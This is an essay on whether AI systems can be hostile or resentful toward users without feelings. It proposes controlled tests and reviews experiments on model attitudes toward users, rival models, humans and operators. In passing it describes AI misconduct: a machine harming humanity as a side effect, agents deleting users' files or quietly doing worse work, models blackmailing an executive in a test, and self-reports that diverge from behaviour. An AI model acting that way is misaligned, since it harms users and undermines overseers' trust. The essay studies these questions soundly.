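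A minority of philosophers accept a theory that defines emotions by the actions they promote, which would allow a machine to be angry without feeling anything. The theory faces objections. One is that grief and depression seem to make people less ready to do anything. The case that a machine without feelings can be hostile would therefore be stronger if it didn't rely on this theory.

### Enemies who never get angry

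Another way to test the argument is to look for hostility with no emotion in it. Aristotle says that anger comes with pain and hatred does not. He defines anger as an impulse, accompanied by pain, to take revenge for an undeserved slight, so nobody could be angry without feeling it. He gives no such definition of hatred, but he says that enmity should be studied through its opposite, friendship, and he does define that. Friendly feeling is wishing someone what you believe to be good things, for their sake and not your own, and being inclined to bring those things about. Turned round, this gives:

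S is an enemy of O if S wants things S believes are bad to happen to O, not as a means to anything else, and is inclined to bring them about.

The reversed definition includes a wish and an inclination but no pain or anger. Aristotle says that a friend shares our pleasures and pains, but he treats this as a *token* of the friend's good wishes. By the same reasoning, an enemy's delight at our failures would be a sign of ill will, not the ill will itself.

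Suppose Marta decided thirty years ago to ruin a former business partner. She buys up his debts, warns lenders about him and rejects every settlement offer, including some that would have made her rich. She never loses her temper. After the bank takes his house, she goes after his pension. Most people would call Marta his enemy, and they would probably be more afraid of her if they learned that she felt nothing.

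A defender of premise 2 can reply that no real person would keep this up for thirty years without feeling anything. Marta would surely be frustrated if her victim got away, and perhaps people call her hostile only because they assume this. This is a fair point about the example, since it's hard to imagine a person without feelings and trust one's reaction to her. But the reasons anyone would give for calling her his enemy are that she harms him, gains nothing by it, and keeps finding new ways to do it. None of these reasons is about her feelings, which matter more to whether she *hates* him, and someone could reasonably say that she is his enemy without hating him.

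The psychologist Robert Sternberg describes a kind of hate close to Marta's. In his theory, hate can combine disgust, anger or fear, and a settled habit of thinking of the target as worthless. When only the last is present, he calls the hate "cold hate". Vendrell Ferran objects that this is merely contempt, and contempt may itself involve feeling.

Institutions are a better test than Marta because we are less tempted to imagine feelings behind what they do. Suppose a local newspaper has for fifty years had a rule against printing anything kind about a certain family. It keeps a file on them and sends a reporter whenever one of their businesses is in trouble. The founder who started the feud is dead, the present editors have never met the family, and the coverage loses the newspaper readers. Each editor may feel only boredom. If the newspaper is hostile to the family, its hostility does not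 consist in anyone's anger.

Björnsson and Hess, in *Corporate Crocodile Tears* (2017), argue that some organisations can have their own equivalents of beliefs, desires and intentions, distinct from those of their members. In LeBar's (2019) summary, they hold that a full moral agent must be able to act freely, to recognise moral considerations and act on them, and to have attitudes such as guilt and indignation. The organisation itself has to meet this standard, so an employee who is indignant on a company's behalf doesn't make the company indignant. Björnsson and Hess think an organisation can meet it, and that its expressions of guilt need not be insincere.

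Shoemaker (2019), in *Blameworthy but Unblamable*, is more doubtful. He accepts that corporations can do blameworthy things but argues that they lack the capacities that angry blame requires of its target. The two sides disagree about emotions such as guilt, but the newspaper doesn't need these to be hostile to the family. It needs only something like a desire and enough organisation to act on it.

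A policy can be harmful for years without being hostile. Kolnai (1935), in an essay on hatred, contrasts the depth of hatred with the satisfaction of getting rid of a troublesome business rival. A shopkeeper who undercuts the shop across the road will lose interest if that shop moves to another city, whereas a newspaper hostile to the shop would send a reporter after it.

A policy may also be too rigid to count as hostility. If a clerk follows a written rule to delay every letter from people with a certain surname, the family can get around the rule by using another name. An enemy would find out and delay those letters too. The rule provides no way to keep targeting the family when circumstances change, and strong feelings about the family would not by themselves give the clerk one. An AI agent that plans its own work could find a way, with or without feelings.

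### Resentment and the demand for regard

People also accuse AI systems of resenting the people they work for, but resentment is harder to separate from feeling than hostility is. In *Freedom and Resentment*, the philosopher P. F. Strawson compares someone who steps on his hand by accident, while trying to help him, with someone who does it out of contempt or a wish to injure him. Both may hurt equally, but he would resent only the second. Resentment responds to the attitude behind an action, because we demand some degree of goodwill or regard from the people we deal with.

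This explains why some excuses work. "He didn't know" and "he was pushed" show that the injury is compatible with the goodwill we demand, so they remove the reason for resenting it. "He's only a child" instead suggests that the demand doesn't apply to him, at least in the usual way. Forgiveness fits the same account. Someone who asks for it admits to having shown an attitude that others could properly resent and disowns it for the future. Someone who forgives accepts this and gives up the resentment.

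All of this could be tested in a machine. Suppose Ana deletes a day of an agent's work. Testers could tell the agent that her hand slipped, that she couldn't be bothered to check what she was deleting, or that she wanted to spoil the work, and then see how it treats her next request. The loss is the same in each case, so if the agent treated her differently depending on the explanation, it would be responding to her regard for it. If an apology also changed its behavior, it would have most of the structure that Strawson describes. But the agent might just be avoiding future losses, since a person who spoils work on purpose will probably do it again. To rule this out, the testers should also make clear that Ana will never have access to its files again.

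Demanding regard from users doesn't seem to be enough for resentment. A bouncer may throw out customers who insult the staff, let them off if they misspoke and readmit them if they apologise. He is enforcing a demand for regard, but he may not resent anybody. A chatbot that ends abusive conversations because its operator told it to is in much the same position.

Perhaps the bouncer doesn't count because he makes the demand on the club's behalf. If he demanded regard for himself, and cared about it for its own sake, he would come closer to resenting the people who refused it. But Strawson describes resentment as something people feel, and contrasts it with moral condemnation, which allows some detachment. A follower of Strawson could add that demanding goodwill from someone, unlike enforcing a rule, consists in being prone to such feelings when they withhold it. Ordinary resentment therefore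 seems to require feeling, and a machine could at most have its structure.

Hostility doesn't depend on resentment. Marta may not care at all what her victim thinks of her. The newspaper demands nothing of the family, and nothing the family said would satisfy it.

Strawson distinguishes taking part in a relationship with someone from taking the "objective attitude" to them, which means seeing them as something to manage, treat, train or avoid. He says we can fight someone we see only in this way, but not quarrel with them. If the phone company's chatbot is coldly hostile to Ana, she has good reason to fight it by complaining to the regulator or changing companies, but it is less clear whether it makes sense to quarrel with it. Strawson also points out that the injury in an insult lies mostly in the attitude it displays. If no attitude lies behind the chatbot's remark that people like her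 never read the terms, Ana has lost some time and perhaps a refund, but nobody has looked down on her, unless someone at the company wrote the line.

### Harm without hostility

In 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, wrote in an often-quoted remark that "the AI does not hate you, nor does it love you," but you are made of atoms that it can use for something else. He was describing a machine that might destroy humanity in the course of an unrelated project without having anything against people, much as a builder might pour concrete over an anthill without having anything against ants.

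Giving Yudkowsky's machine feelings would not make it hostile. Suppose it took great pleasure in its project and was frustrated whenever it ran short of atoms. It would still leave people alone if someone offered it a more convenient supply. Marta, however, would not accept any substitute for her partner's ruin. They differ in what they are trying to achieve, whether or not the machine has emotions. Similarly, a coding agent that deletes a user's files to make room for its own is not hostile, but it would be if it deleted them because they belonged to her.

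Strawson might say that people resent indifference as well as malevolence, so a victim of Yudkowsky's machine could resent it, but that resentment wouldn't make the machine hostile.

The argument that a machine without feelings cannot be hostile therefore fails if hostility means being set against someone as an end in itself. It may still succeed against the claim that a machine *hates* its users, since many leading accounts of hatred include feeling. A wide dispositionalist view of attitudes also requires feeling for full hostility. The table covers a hypothetical system that has no feelings but does have the beliefs, goals and tendencies each view requires.

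| What the attitude is | Must its subject feel emotions to have them? | Can the system have it? | A suitable name for what it has |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tendency to have various emotions toward someone (Royzman and colleagues) | Yes | No | Hostile behaviour |
| The same | No, because emotions are judgements or motives | Yes | Functional hatred |
| An emotion in its own right (Elster, Landweer) | Yes | No | Hostile behaviour |
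| The same | No | Yes, even if it lasts only a minute | A functional episode of hatred |
| Regarding someone as evil, in a way one can feel (Vendrell Ferran) | Either answer, since hate has a feeling of its own | Only in part, through its slanted view and search for faults | A hostile view of the person |
| Being set against someone as an end in itself (Marta, the newspaper) | Either answer | Yes | Cold hostility |
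| Resentment that one feels at another's ill will or indifference (Strawson) | Yes | No | Enforcing a demand for regard |
| Resentment as a demand for regard and nothing more | Either answer | Yes | Resentment in structure only |
| Harming someone as a side effect (Yudkowsky's machine) | Either answer | Yes, but this is not hostility, and adding feelings would not make it so | Indifference |

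## Testing whether the behaviour is stable

Suppose Ana works at a software company and thinks its coding agent is hostile to her. The agent keeps notes on the programmers it works with, so it could recognise her from week to week. Even if its hostility involved no feeling, the agent should treat her worse than it treats similar colleagues, and keep doing so when someone changes details unrelated to her. Testers can check both without knowing whether the agent feels anything.

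### Why asking the agent is not enough

A model can describe itself the same way every time and still behave differently, so asking the agent what it thinks of Ana, though the quickest test, is not enough. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, gave the models 300 questionnaire items about their own habits, such as refusing requests or adding disclaimers, and repeated every item 30 times. Separately, 151 people rated samples of the models' replies to ordinary requests.

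The models' self-descriptions barely changed between runs, with correlations of at least 0.965 (1 would be perfect agreement). But their average correlation with people's ratings was only 0.09, and the highest for any trait was 0.40, for wordiness. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less cautious than the average model, while people rated it much more cautious. Noise in the ratings doesn't explain the gap, because accurate self-descriptions could still have reached correlations of 0.55 to 0.78. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) had already found a similar gap with questionnaires about human traits.

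Asking for choices instead of descriptions has its own problems. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes. A single ranking for each model predicted 94% of the choices it had not been fitted to, but the paper is about the gap between such rankings and behaviour. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) warn that forcing a choice between two options mixes real preferences with effects of the question format. A forum post, *do llms have desires*, points out that people also show what they value by working harder for it, which a model can't do by choosing between two options. Testers should therefore give the agent work for Ana and for someone else and compare the results, rather than ask it whom it would prefer to help.

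### The procedure in order

1. Fix the subject, relation and object. Here the subject is the agent with its notes, running on one version of a model. The relation is hostility and the object is Ana. The testers should also state the period and the range of situations that the claim covers.

2. Choose conduct that would show the attitude. *From Representations to Behaviors* (2026) makes the point that one action can serve different functions in different situations, and that different actions can express one tendency. A blunt review might be an insult on a quiet day and a favour an hour before a deadline. So the testers should look at several things, such as insults, missing help and bugs that the agent failed to mention. They should also avoid telling it how to behave. As Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, point out, a model that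 has instructions to act in a certain way may only be following them.

3. Add a matched control object. This could be Eva, a colleague with the same job and a similar record. The testers send the same code under each name. (A man would be a poor control, because a gap might then reflect how the agent treats women.) They should also check that the agent isn't just reacting to the word "Ana", for example by putting her name in a file path in one of Eva's requests. Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, used a similar check. They told models that the highest-scoring move in a game would bring a penalty, such as less computing power, and varied its strength from 0 to 10. At 0 there was no penalty, so a model that still avoided the move was probably reacting to the words. Only 5 of 48 combinations of model and consequence showed a coherent trade-off.

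4. Repeat the same prompt. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a single reply may be a fluke. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, use the term "sampling stability" for giving the same answer when the same prompt is repeated.

5. Vary the wording and the order. "Perturbation stability" is their term for giving the same answer when such details change. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, recommends six to ten paraphrases, with two experts checking that they all ask for the same thing. Paraphrases that are nearly identical will hide instability, and ones that change the task will create it.

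6. Vary the situation. The agent might review Ana's code, answer her questions and write her a reference. "Consistency" means showing the same tendency across changes as large as these.

7. Repeat the test on later days and on later versions of the model. If the gap disappears in a new version, the claim may still be true of the old one. Testers should record the version they used, and not wait too long. Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, never ran one of their safety tests on Qwen3 235B, because it was retired on 9 October 2026.

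Extra repetitions of one prompt can't make up for having too few wordings. A simplified version of Kishore's formula shows why:

error variance of the average = (variance between wordings ÷ number of wordings) + (variance between runs ÷ total number of runs)

Suppose the variance is 1 between wordings and 4 between runs, and the testers can do 40 runs. If they use one wording 40 times, the error variance is 1 + 0.1, or 1.1. If they use eight wordings five times each, it is 0.125 + 0.1, or about 0.23.

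Someone then has to score the replies, ideally without knowing who received them. If a language model does the scoring, the same problem arises. In Kishore's simulated data, the reliability of a model's scores was 0.93 when it repeated them with one prompt, but only 0.74 as a guide to the scores that other prompts and models would give. Kishore also built in a bias toward longer texts, and none of the usual reliability checks revealed it. A model scoring harshness might treat every short reply as curt, so people should score a sample too.

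### Stable answers about gambles

Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues at the research organisation Rethink Priorities carried out much of this procedure for attitudes to risk. They asked models to choose between a sure amount of imaginary money, called tokens, and a gamble with an equal chance of paying 20 tokens or nothing. They tested eleven sure amounts, from 5 to 15 tokens, and gave the models each choice 50 times. They used the answers to estimate the sure amount at which a model would pick each option half the time, which economists call the certainty equivalent. It should be close to 10 for a model that chooses only by average payoff, and lower for one that avoids risk.

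They measured sampling stability as the standard deviation of this number, and perturbation stability as the largest difference between versions of the task. They changed the order of the options, the answer format, and whether the eleven amounts appeared together or separately. They also tested 37 "structural" variants, which rewrote the prompt in styles that included legalese and detective fiction, and 31 "semantic" variants, most of which added a sentence such as "It is a Tuesday." For these two groups, they reported the spread of only the steadiest 80% of results, which makes the models look somewhat more stable than they were.

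Among fifteen OpenAI models, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.6, newer and larger models generally gave steadier answers. In a comparison of four recent models from different companies, the spread on repeated prompts was 0.002 tokens for Gemini 3.8 Flash, 0.030 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.034 for Grok 4.6 and 0.312 for Claude Opus 5. Reversing the order of the options moved Opus 5's certainty equivalent by 0.95 tokens and did not change the others'.

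These numbers measure spread, so larger ones mean less stability. By this measure, Opus 5 was the least stable of the four models, although a shift of about one token on a gamble worth ten is fairly modest. Mikaelson and colleagues write that Opus 5 is "substantially more stable than the other models", but they appear to have read their table backwards.

They attribute the trend to newer models more often calculating the average payoff and acting on it. A calculation gives the same answer however the question is worded, so the steadiness may come from a rule rather than a settled attitude to risk. Answers were less steady in some realistic stories that didn't make clear what the model should aim for. Small changes to the prompt in those stories moved the certainty equivalent by 15% to 24% of the range of payoffs, compared with 1% to 6% in stories where a bad result had a definite consequence,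 such as a bridge closing. A coding agent has no formula for how kindly to treat Ana, so steady answers about gambles give little reason to expect steady treatment of her.

A model's choices can also stay stable under rewording but change with the situation. GPT-5.6 Sol hardly reacted to rewording, but it grew more cautious as the stakes rose. It was risk-neutral when the average payoff was $10, but at $10 million it would accept a guaranteed amount about 8% below the average to avoid the gamble. Kimi K3's choices depended on the recipient. It would accept about 7.8 guaranteed tokens when choosing for a person but required 9.6 when choosing for itself.

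Refusal rates can depend on both the model version and the order of the options. Claude Opus 5 refused none of the 17,750 prompts it received, but Opus 5.5 refused so many that Mikaelson and colleagues left it out of their main analysis. On a question about how much autonomy an AI should have, Opus 5.5 refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% of the time when the sure option came first, so testing only one order would have been badly misleading.

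### The situation can matter more than the wording

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, asked five models to compare two countries on questions such as which has "better vibes" or is more democratic. The models answered each question either by itself or while working on a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a vlog script. For Llama 3.3 70B, switching between these contexts significantly changed the choices in 22 of 60 comparisons (37%). Paraphrasing did so in 3 of 30 (10%), and changing the setting that controls randomness did so in 8 of 150 (5%), about the rate expected by chance.

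In a second experiment, the models compared 50 outcomes, such as saving lives, receiving money and stopping an AI's shutdown. They ranked the outcomes in a very similar order in every context, with an average correlation of 0.96, but about 61% of the outcomes changed rank between at least two contexts. The rate at which a model would trade one outcome for another was typically 2.5 times as high in one context as in another. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death in six of seven world regions. It did so in two regions for the vlog script and in none for the other three contexts, which included news articles. Whether a tester found this alarming result would therefore have depended on which context they chose.

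All five models leaned further toward richer countries when asked the bare question than they did on average, so the bare question was not a neutral baseline either. Testers who ask Ana's agent about her with no task attached are testing one more situation, and perhaps an unusual one.

Trhlik and colleagues leave open whether context changes a model's preferences or only its guess about what readers expect. This matters for hostility because an agent that insults Ana in a Reddit post may just be imitating Reddit. Their results still fit those on gambles. Context changed the models' choices more often on matters of taste than on questions with a factual answer, and an opinion of Ana is closer to a matter of taste.

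Lopez-Sola and colleagues compared the variation within models to the variation between them. Eight models each answered 42 questions ten times, on topics such as human nature, morality and authority. Two runs of the same model gave different answers 13% of the time on average, compared with 22% for runs of two different models. DeepSeek V4 Flash's answers differed between runs 21% of the time, so a single run is weak evidence of how it differs from other models. Opus 5's answers differed only 5% of the time, the lowest rate of the eight, although it had been the least steady of four models on gambles. So it makes little sense to call a model "stable" without specifying the kind of question.

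The same study suggests including long conversations in a test. One-sentence instructions such as "You are a philosopher" hardly changed the models' scores on a separate questionnaire about whether the world is safe or good, though they did change answers to the 42 questions. A 60-message conversation between two copies of a model changed both. A test that uses only fresh conversations could therefore miss hostility that builds up over an afternoon. (These are all questionnaire answers, so they may not match how the models behave.)

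### A worked example

Imagine that Ana and Eva both work with two coding agents, Alder and Cedar. Testers send each agent identical requests from both women, in four situations and two wordings, and run every request 20 times. Raters who can't see the names score the replies from 0 (courteous and helpful) to 10 (insulting or useless). The table gives invented average scores, rounded to whole numbers. Ana's scores are the same for both agents.

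| Situation and wording | Ana, from either agent | Eva, from Alder | Eva, from Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing code, wording 1 | 7 | 3 | 8 |
| Reviewing code, wording 2 | 8 | 4 | 7 |
| Answering a question, wording 1 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Answering a question, wording 2 | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| Writing a reference, wording 1 | 9 | 3 | 8 |
| Writing a reference, wording 2 | 8 | 2 | 9 |
| Scheduling work, wording 1 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
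| Scheduling work, wording 2 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Average | 6.5 | 2.5 | 6.25 |

The mean difference between Ana and Eva is 4 points for Alder and 0.25 for Cedar.

Alder's scores average 4.5 overall, with Ana's average 2 points higher and Eva's 2 points lower. Across the 16 scores, the object therefore accounts for 16 × 2², or 64, of the total squared distance from 4.5. That total is 90, so the object's share of the variance is 64 ÷ 90, or 71%. For Cedar, the same calculation gives 0.25 ÷ 49.75, or about 0.5%. The situation accounts for 93% of the variance in Cedar's scores, because Cedar is much harsher in references than in scheduling, whoever is asking.

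Alder passes the test. It treated Ana worse in all eight comparisons, by between 2.5 points in scheduling and 6 in references. Cedar has a harsh tone but does not single her out. Ana could not tell the two agents apart from her own conversations, however many she saved, because both treat her equally badly.

Even if Alder treated the two women alike, Ana would come out worse in all four situations about one time in 16 by chance, so a real test should include many more situations. Alder's behaviour might also have an innocent explanation, such as a note that Ana's code once caused a serious failure. Cedar isn't hostile to Ana in particular, but it might be hostile to programmers in general. To check, the testers would need a control who isn't a programmer.

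### How much variation an attitude allows

Alder's scores for Ana range from 4 to 9, which may seem too wide for a stable attitude. But people vary a great deal too. *Personas Are Not People* (2026) writes behaviour as

Y = τ + s(X) + ε

where τ is a person's stable level, s(X) is their response to the situation and ε is noise. According to *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026), the psychologist William Fleeson found that differences between people typically account for only 20% to 40% of the variation in how they express broad personality traits. The rest is variation within the same person. Even trivial things may have an effect. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) cites experiments in which the smell of cinnamon rolls made people more helpful and the noise of a lawnmower made them less so.

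An attitude toward Ana therefore requires a higher τ for her than for Eva, but the harshness scores for both women can rise and fall with the situation.

For the same reason, testers should not treat 71% as a pass mark. Suppose they add security audits, in which Alder scores 10 toward Ana and 6 toward Eva in both wordings. The mean difference is still 4 points, but the object's share falls to 55% because the audits add variation unrelated to either woman. Since the share depends partly on which situations the testers chose, they should also check whether the same woman gets the higher score in each one.

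Lee's warning about averages also applies to the mean difference. If Alder were 8 points harsher toward Ana in references and no harsher in the other three situations, the mean difference would be 2 points, but the testers would have found only that it writes her harsher references.

Before they run the test, the testers should list any exceptions they would accept, such as politeness when a manager is copied in.

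A gap that never varied would be suspicious. If Alder were exactly 4 points harsher toward Ana whatever she asked for, that would look more like the effect of a line in its notes telling it to be curt with her than like a person's dislike.

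## What experiments show about attitudes toward users, rivals and humans

Alder and Cedar are imaginary, and real experiments have rarely tested for hostility so directly. Most measure something related, such as how friendly a user seems to a model, or which of two company names the model pairs with the word "wonderful". There is a fair amount of this evidence on users and rival models, less on humans as a group, and almost none on operators.

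### Impressions of users

A model hostile to a user would probably have a low opinion of them. Deas and McKeown (2025), in *Artificial Impressions*, looked for such opinions in three small open models. They used two scales from research on human stereotypes: warmth (roughly, how well-meaning someone seems) and competence.

The researchers needed messages from users with known traits, so they had each model write its own set. For example, they might ask a model for a message that a "friendly and meticulous" user would send to a chatbot. They paired 131 words for warmth or coldness with 104 for competence or its absence, and each model wrote about 275,000 messages. Human raters compared a sample of the messages, and their judgments mostly matched the intended traits.

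Deas and McKeown then sent the messages back to the models and asked for an impression of the writer. When the question was about "me", the answers matched the original traits only 48% to 57% of the time, where guessing would have scored 50%. The models tended to call everyone warm and competent, so a chatbot's compliment tells a user almost nothing about herself. When the question was about "the author of the following text", the match rose to between 60% and 81%.

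Probes did better, using the models' internal activity to tell warm writers from cold ones with 80% to 90% accuracy and competent from incompetent ones with 75% to 85%. The activity therefore carries information about how friendly or able a writer sounds. That is at most a belief about the user, which could be correct, and a model could hold it without being hostile to the user.

The impressions correlated with differences in the replies. Deas and McKeown had a much larger model rate replies to the opening messages of 2,000 real conversations on a scale from 1 to 9. With message and reply length held fixed, the odds of a higher rating were 1.6 to 2.9 times as high for writers at the warm end of the probe's scale as for those at the cold end, depending on the model. Writers who scored low on competence got replies with more hedging.

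This doesn't show that the impression caused the worse reply. Curt messages often leave out details, and anyone would give a worse answer to a vague question. A better test would change the model's internal impression and keep the message the same. Researchers can do this for some traits. *What Kind of User Are You?*, by Chen, Wu and colleagues, identified directions in the activity of several open chatbots that correspond to a user's apparent gender, age, education and socioeconomic status. In a similar informal experiment, steering three small open models toward an impression of a higher-status user raised the salaries they recommended by 141%.

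Larger models seem to let their guesses about users affect their advice less. In the same informal work, Gemini 3.1 Pro responded to two users, one who mentioned Aspen and boarding school and one who worked double shifts. It estimated the first user's income at about ten times the second's, but the salaries it recommended differed by only about 2%. Its book and travel recommendations did shift with cues about the user. Even if a model has a low opinion of someone, that opinion may not affect how it treats them.

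In *Artificial Impressions*, Deas and McKeown compared texts in African American Language with matched counterparts in the English typical of white Americans. The probes scored the African American Language versions as clearly less competent and slightly less warm. This is the paper's closest result to an attitude toward a kind of person, and the matched pairs provide something like the control object that a test of Ana's agent would need. Showing that the lower scores lead to worse treatment would take a further experiment. Deas and McKeown call "impression" an analogy and don't suggest that the models actively form impressions of anyone. They also looked only at first messages, so their results don't show whether a model's view of a user becomes more negative over a long quarrel.

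### When Claude ends a conversation

Some versions of Claude can end a conversation with a persistently abusive user. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025) presents this mainly as a precaution in case the models' welfare matters, which the company considers very uncertain. It cites tests in which Claude Opus 4 showed a strong preference against harmful tasks, "apparent distress" when real users sought harmful content, and a tendency to end harmful conversations in simulations.

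The announcement gives no numbers for any of these. Its examples are requests for sexual content involving minors and for help with large-scale violence, so the evidence is at least as much about what users wanted as about how they treated Claude. In October 2026 the company also banned "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward its models, with an exception for ordinary frustration. According to *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects* (Goa, 2026), the company has never published how often Claude ends a conversation.

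An aversion to abuse, if Claude has one, would not imply hostility toward the abuser. A shop assistant who walks away from a shouting customer may only want the shouting to stop. Any hostility would have to show elsewhere, perhaps in how she served him the next day. With Claude, the user can open a new chat immediately, and unless something carries over from the old one, Claude can't know that this is the same person. Leaving a chat would also be an odd way to act on hostility, since Claude could do more damage by staying and giving bad advice.

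Anthropic instructs Claude to end a conversation only as a last resort after several attempts to redirect it, or when the user asks, and never when someone may be at imminent risk. A chat that ends under these rules therefore partly reflects the rules, not just any attitude Claude may have toward the user.

In *The LLM Has Left The Chat*, Ensign, Sleight and Fish (2025) had three open models continue real conversations and let them leave at each user message, with fewer conditions attached. The models left between 0.28% and 32% of conversations, depending on the model and how the researchers offered the exit. These rates are probably too high, because the method produced false alarms and a different model had written the earlier replies. The researchers' corrected range is 0.06% to 7%.

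Researchers also reviewed all 8,319 conversations that one model, Qwen 2.5 7B, left in one of the datasets. The triggers included abusive users, disgusting topics, users who pretended to be the assistant, and users who corrected the model's mistakes. In some of the correction cases, the user was right and the model appeared to leave because it had lost confidence in its own answers, which would be strange to call hostility toward the user. Leaving rates also changed with the wording of the offer to leave, so they are an unreliable measure of any stable attitude.

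Testers could find out fairly easily what the aversion is directed at. They could give Claude one conversation in which the user insults it and another in which the user directs the same insults at an absent colleague. If Claude left both equally often, its aversion would seem to be to the abuse. Testers could then have the abusive user return, identified by a note, and politely ask for help with a spreadsheet. If Claude gave him worse help than it gives a stranger, that would be a reason to suspect an attitude toward him.

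### Rival models

*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) reports 72 experiments on eight models and offers evidence on whether chatbots look down on their competitors. In the main task, a model received two names, such as GPT and Gemini, and a list of good words (love, peace) and bad words (hate, war), and had to write one of the names after each word.

The score is the share of words that the model assigned in its own favour. Suppose GPT-4o gets ten good words and ten bad ones. If it writes "GPT" after nine of the good words and "Gemini" after eight of the bad ones, it scores 17 out of 20, or 85%. A model with no preference would score about 50%.

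GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 all scored between 87% and 98% on the companies' public websites. When Lehr and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-4o through the developer interface, the preference disappeared, with scores of 53% against Gemini and 51% against Claude. This was probably because the website's system prompt identifies the model as ChatGPT, and the developer interface had no such prompt.

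So they added one line to the prompt that identified the model either correctly or as a rival. They measured preferences between the models, between the companies that made them, and between those companies' chief executives.

| Model and preference measured | Score when the prompt gave its true identity | Score when the prompt said it was the rival |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: GPT over Gemini | 94% | 0.2% |
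| GPT-4o: OpenAI over Google | 98% | 10% |
| GPT-4o: Sam Altman (OpenAI) over Sundar Pichai (Google) | 38% | 9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash: Gemini over GPT | 99% | 56% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash: Google over OpenAI | 85% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash: Pichai over Altman | 96% | 95% |

This is strong evidence against the claim that GPT-4o has a fixed attitude toward Gemini. The same weights assigned the bad words to Gemini under one prompt and the good words under another that gave the model a different name. GPT-4o much more consistently preferred whichever model it had been told it was, even when that was "Kingo", a model that Lehr and colleagues made up.

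One could still say that the ChatGPT character looks down on Gemini, since that character appears whenever the prompt calls for it. But if the character is defined partly as not being Gemini, this is close to saying that it prefers itself.

By contrast, Gemini 2.0 Flash's preference for Pichai over Altman barely moved when the model's supposed identity changed, as a stable attitude toward a named person should. This preference may be weak evidence of such an attitude, because Lehr and colleagues think the executives' fame affected the scores. Still, a claim that a model has a stable attitude toward a named rival would need a similar result.

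The word task is also limited because the model must assign every negative word to one of two names. A model that liked itself and had no objection to Gemini would still write "Gemini" after "hate", so a score of 98% could reflect either self-regard or contempt for Gemini. Adding a third name, or letting the model answer "neither", would help tell these apart.

Lehr and colleagues also had the models rate each option in a decision separately. In one decision, an executive asked about a candidate for a marketing job who had praised one model and been dismissive of another. When GPT-4o's prompt said it was ChatGPT, it scored the candidate who praised GPT at 5.17 out of 7 and the one who praised Gemini at 4.98. When the prompt said it was Gemini, the scores were 5.05 and 5.12, respectively. The other decisions concerned security software and a medical chatbot, each built on one model or the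 other. In 20 of 24 comparisons, the models rated the option that matched their assigned identity significantly higher.

The differences were often less than a quarter of a point, though Lehr and colleagues point out that these are statistically large because models use such a narrow part of the scale. A claim of hostility depends on how low the ratings are, as well as on the gap between them. As ChatGPT, GPT-4o rated the security software 5.74 out of 7 when GPT powered it and 5.62 when Gemini did. A model hostile to Gemini would be unlikely to rate a product that uses it so highly.

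Lehr and colleagues think the models were doing more than acting the part that the prompt assigned, partly because telling them to be neutral and unbiased made little difference. That seems to me a weak general test of role play, since an actor might keep favouring his character's side without meaning to.

A better argument comes from an experiment that assigned the models no identity and replaced the names with words such as "me" and "them". Both models tested still paired "me" with the good words. This is still a preference, though the models may well have learned it from human text.

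### Humans as a group

Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people favour their own group even when the groups are meaningless. Language models show a similar bias. When Hu and colleagues had models complete sentences that began "We are" or "They are", the "We" sentences tended to be more positive. But "they" could refer to anyone, so the result is only weak evidence of how models regard humans in particular.

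Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, made humans the other group in a simulation with 64 AI agents. They split the participants into two groups with no history or purpose. In each round, an agent divided points between two recipients by choosing one of 13 columns in a table. The columns ranged from favouring the first recipient to favouring the second, with roughly fair splits in the middle. The three kinds of table differed in how much the other side lost for each point gained.

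When both groups consisted of agents, the agents shifted their choices toward their own group in all three kinds of table. When Wang and colleagues described the other group as entirely human, the shift disappeared, and the agents chose columns near the middle, much as they did when both recipients belonged to the same group.

The agents treated humans more fairly than they treated other agents, which on its face counts against a general hostility to humans. Wang and colleagues think the agents still have a bias against humans, absorbed from human writing, but that a learned norm about treating humans well suppresses it. That could be right, but simpler explanations fit the result equally well. The agents may have had no bias against humans, or they may have recognised a test of whether AI is fair to people and given the obvious answer.

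Even the bias between agents isn't clearly hostility. The tables made every gain for one side a loss for the other, so an agent that only wanted its own group to do well would have chosen the same columns as one that wanted the other group to suffer. Testers could distinguish the two by adding a column that takes ten points from the other group and gives the agent's own group nothing, which only a hostile agent would have a reason to choose.

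### Operators

Direct evidence about attitudes toward operators is still thin in 2026. In Lehr and colleagues' experiments, the preference for OpenAI over Google largely followed the assigned identity. It also concerned the companies that develop the models, which are operators only when they run their own chatbots. In interviews with Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 expressed tentative trust in the company, but a model's description of its own attitudes is poor evidence of them. In a well-known test, models could blackmail an executive, but this raises questions about motive more than about lasting attitudes.

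A proper test would resemble the one for Ana and Eva. Testers could give the phone company's chatbot the same work under system prompts from two companies, one of which had treated it badly in an earlier exchange recorded in the chatbot's notes, and compare the quality of the work. They should look for mistakes and omissions more than open defiance, because post-training teaches models to follow operators' instructions, and a hostile model might still follow them but do so badly.

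### Whether a model can have an implicit attitude

Psychologists call an attitude implicit if it comes from automatic processing rather than deliberate thought. Someone may sincerely say that all accents are equally good and still react badly to one. If models had implicit attitudes, a chatbot could be hostile to users without ever showing it in its considered answers.

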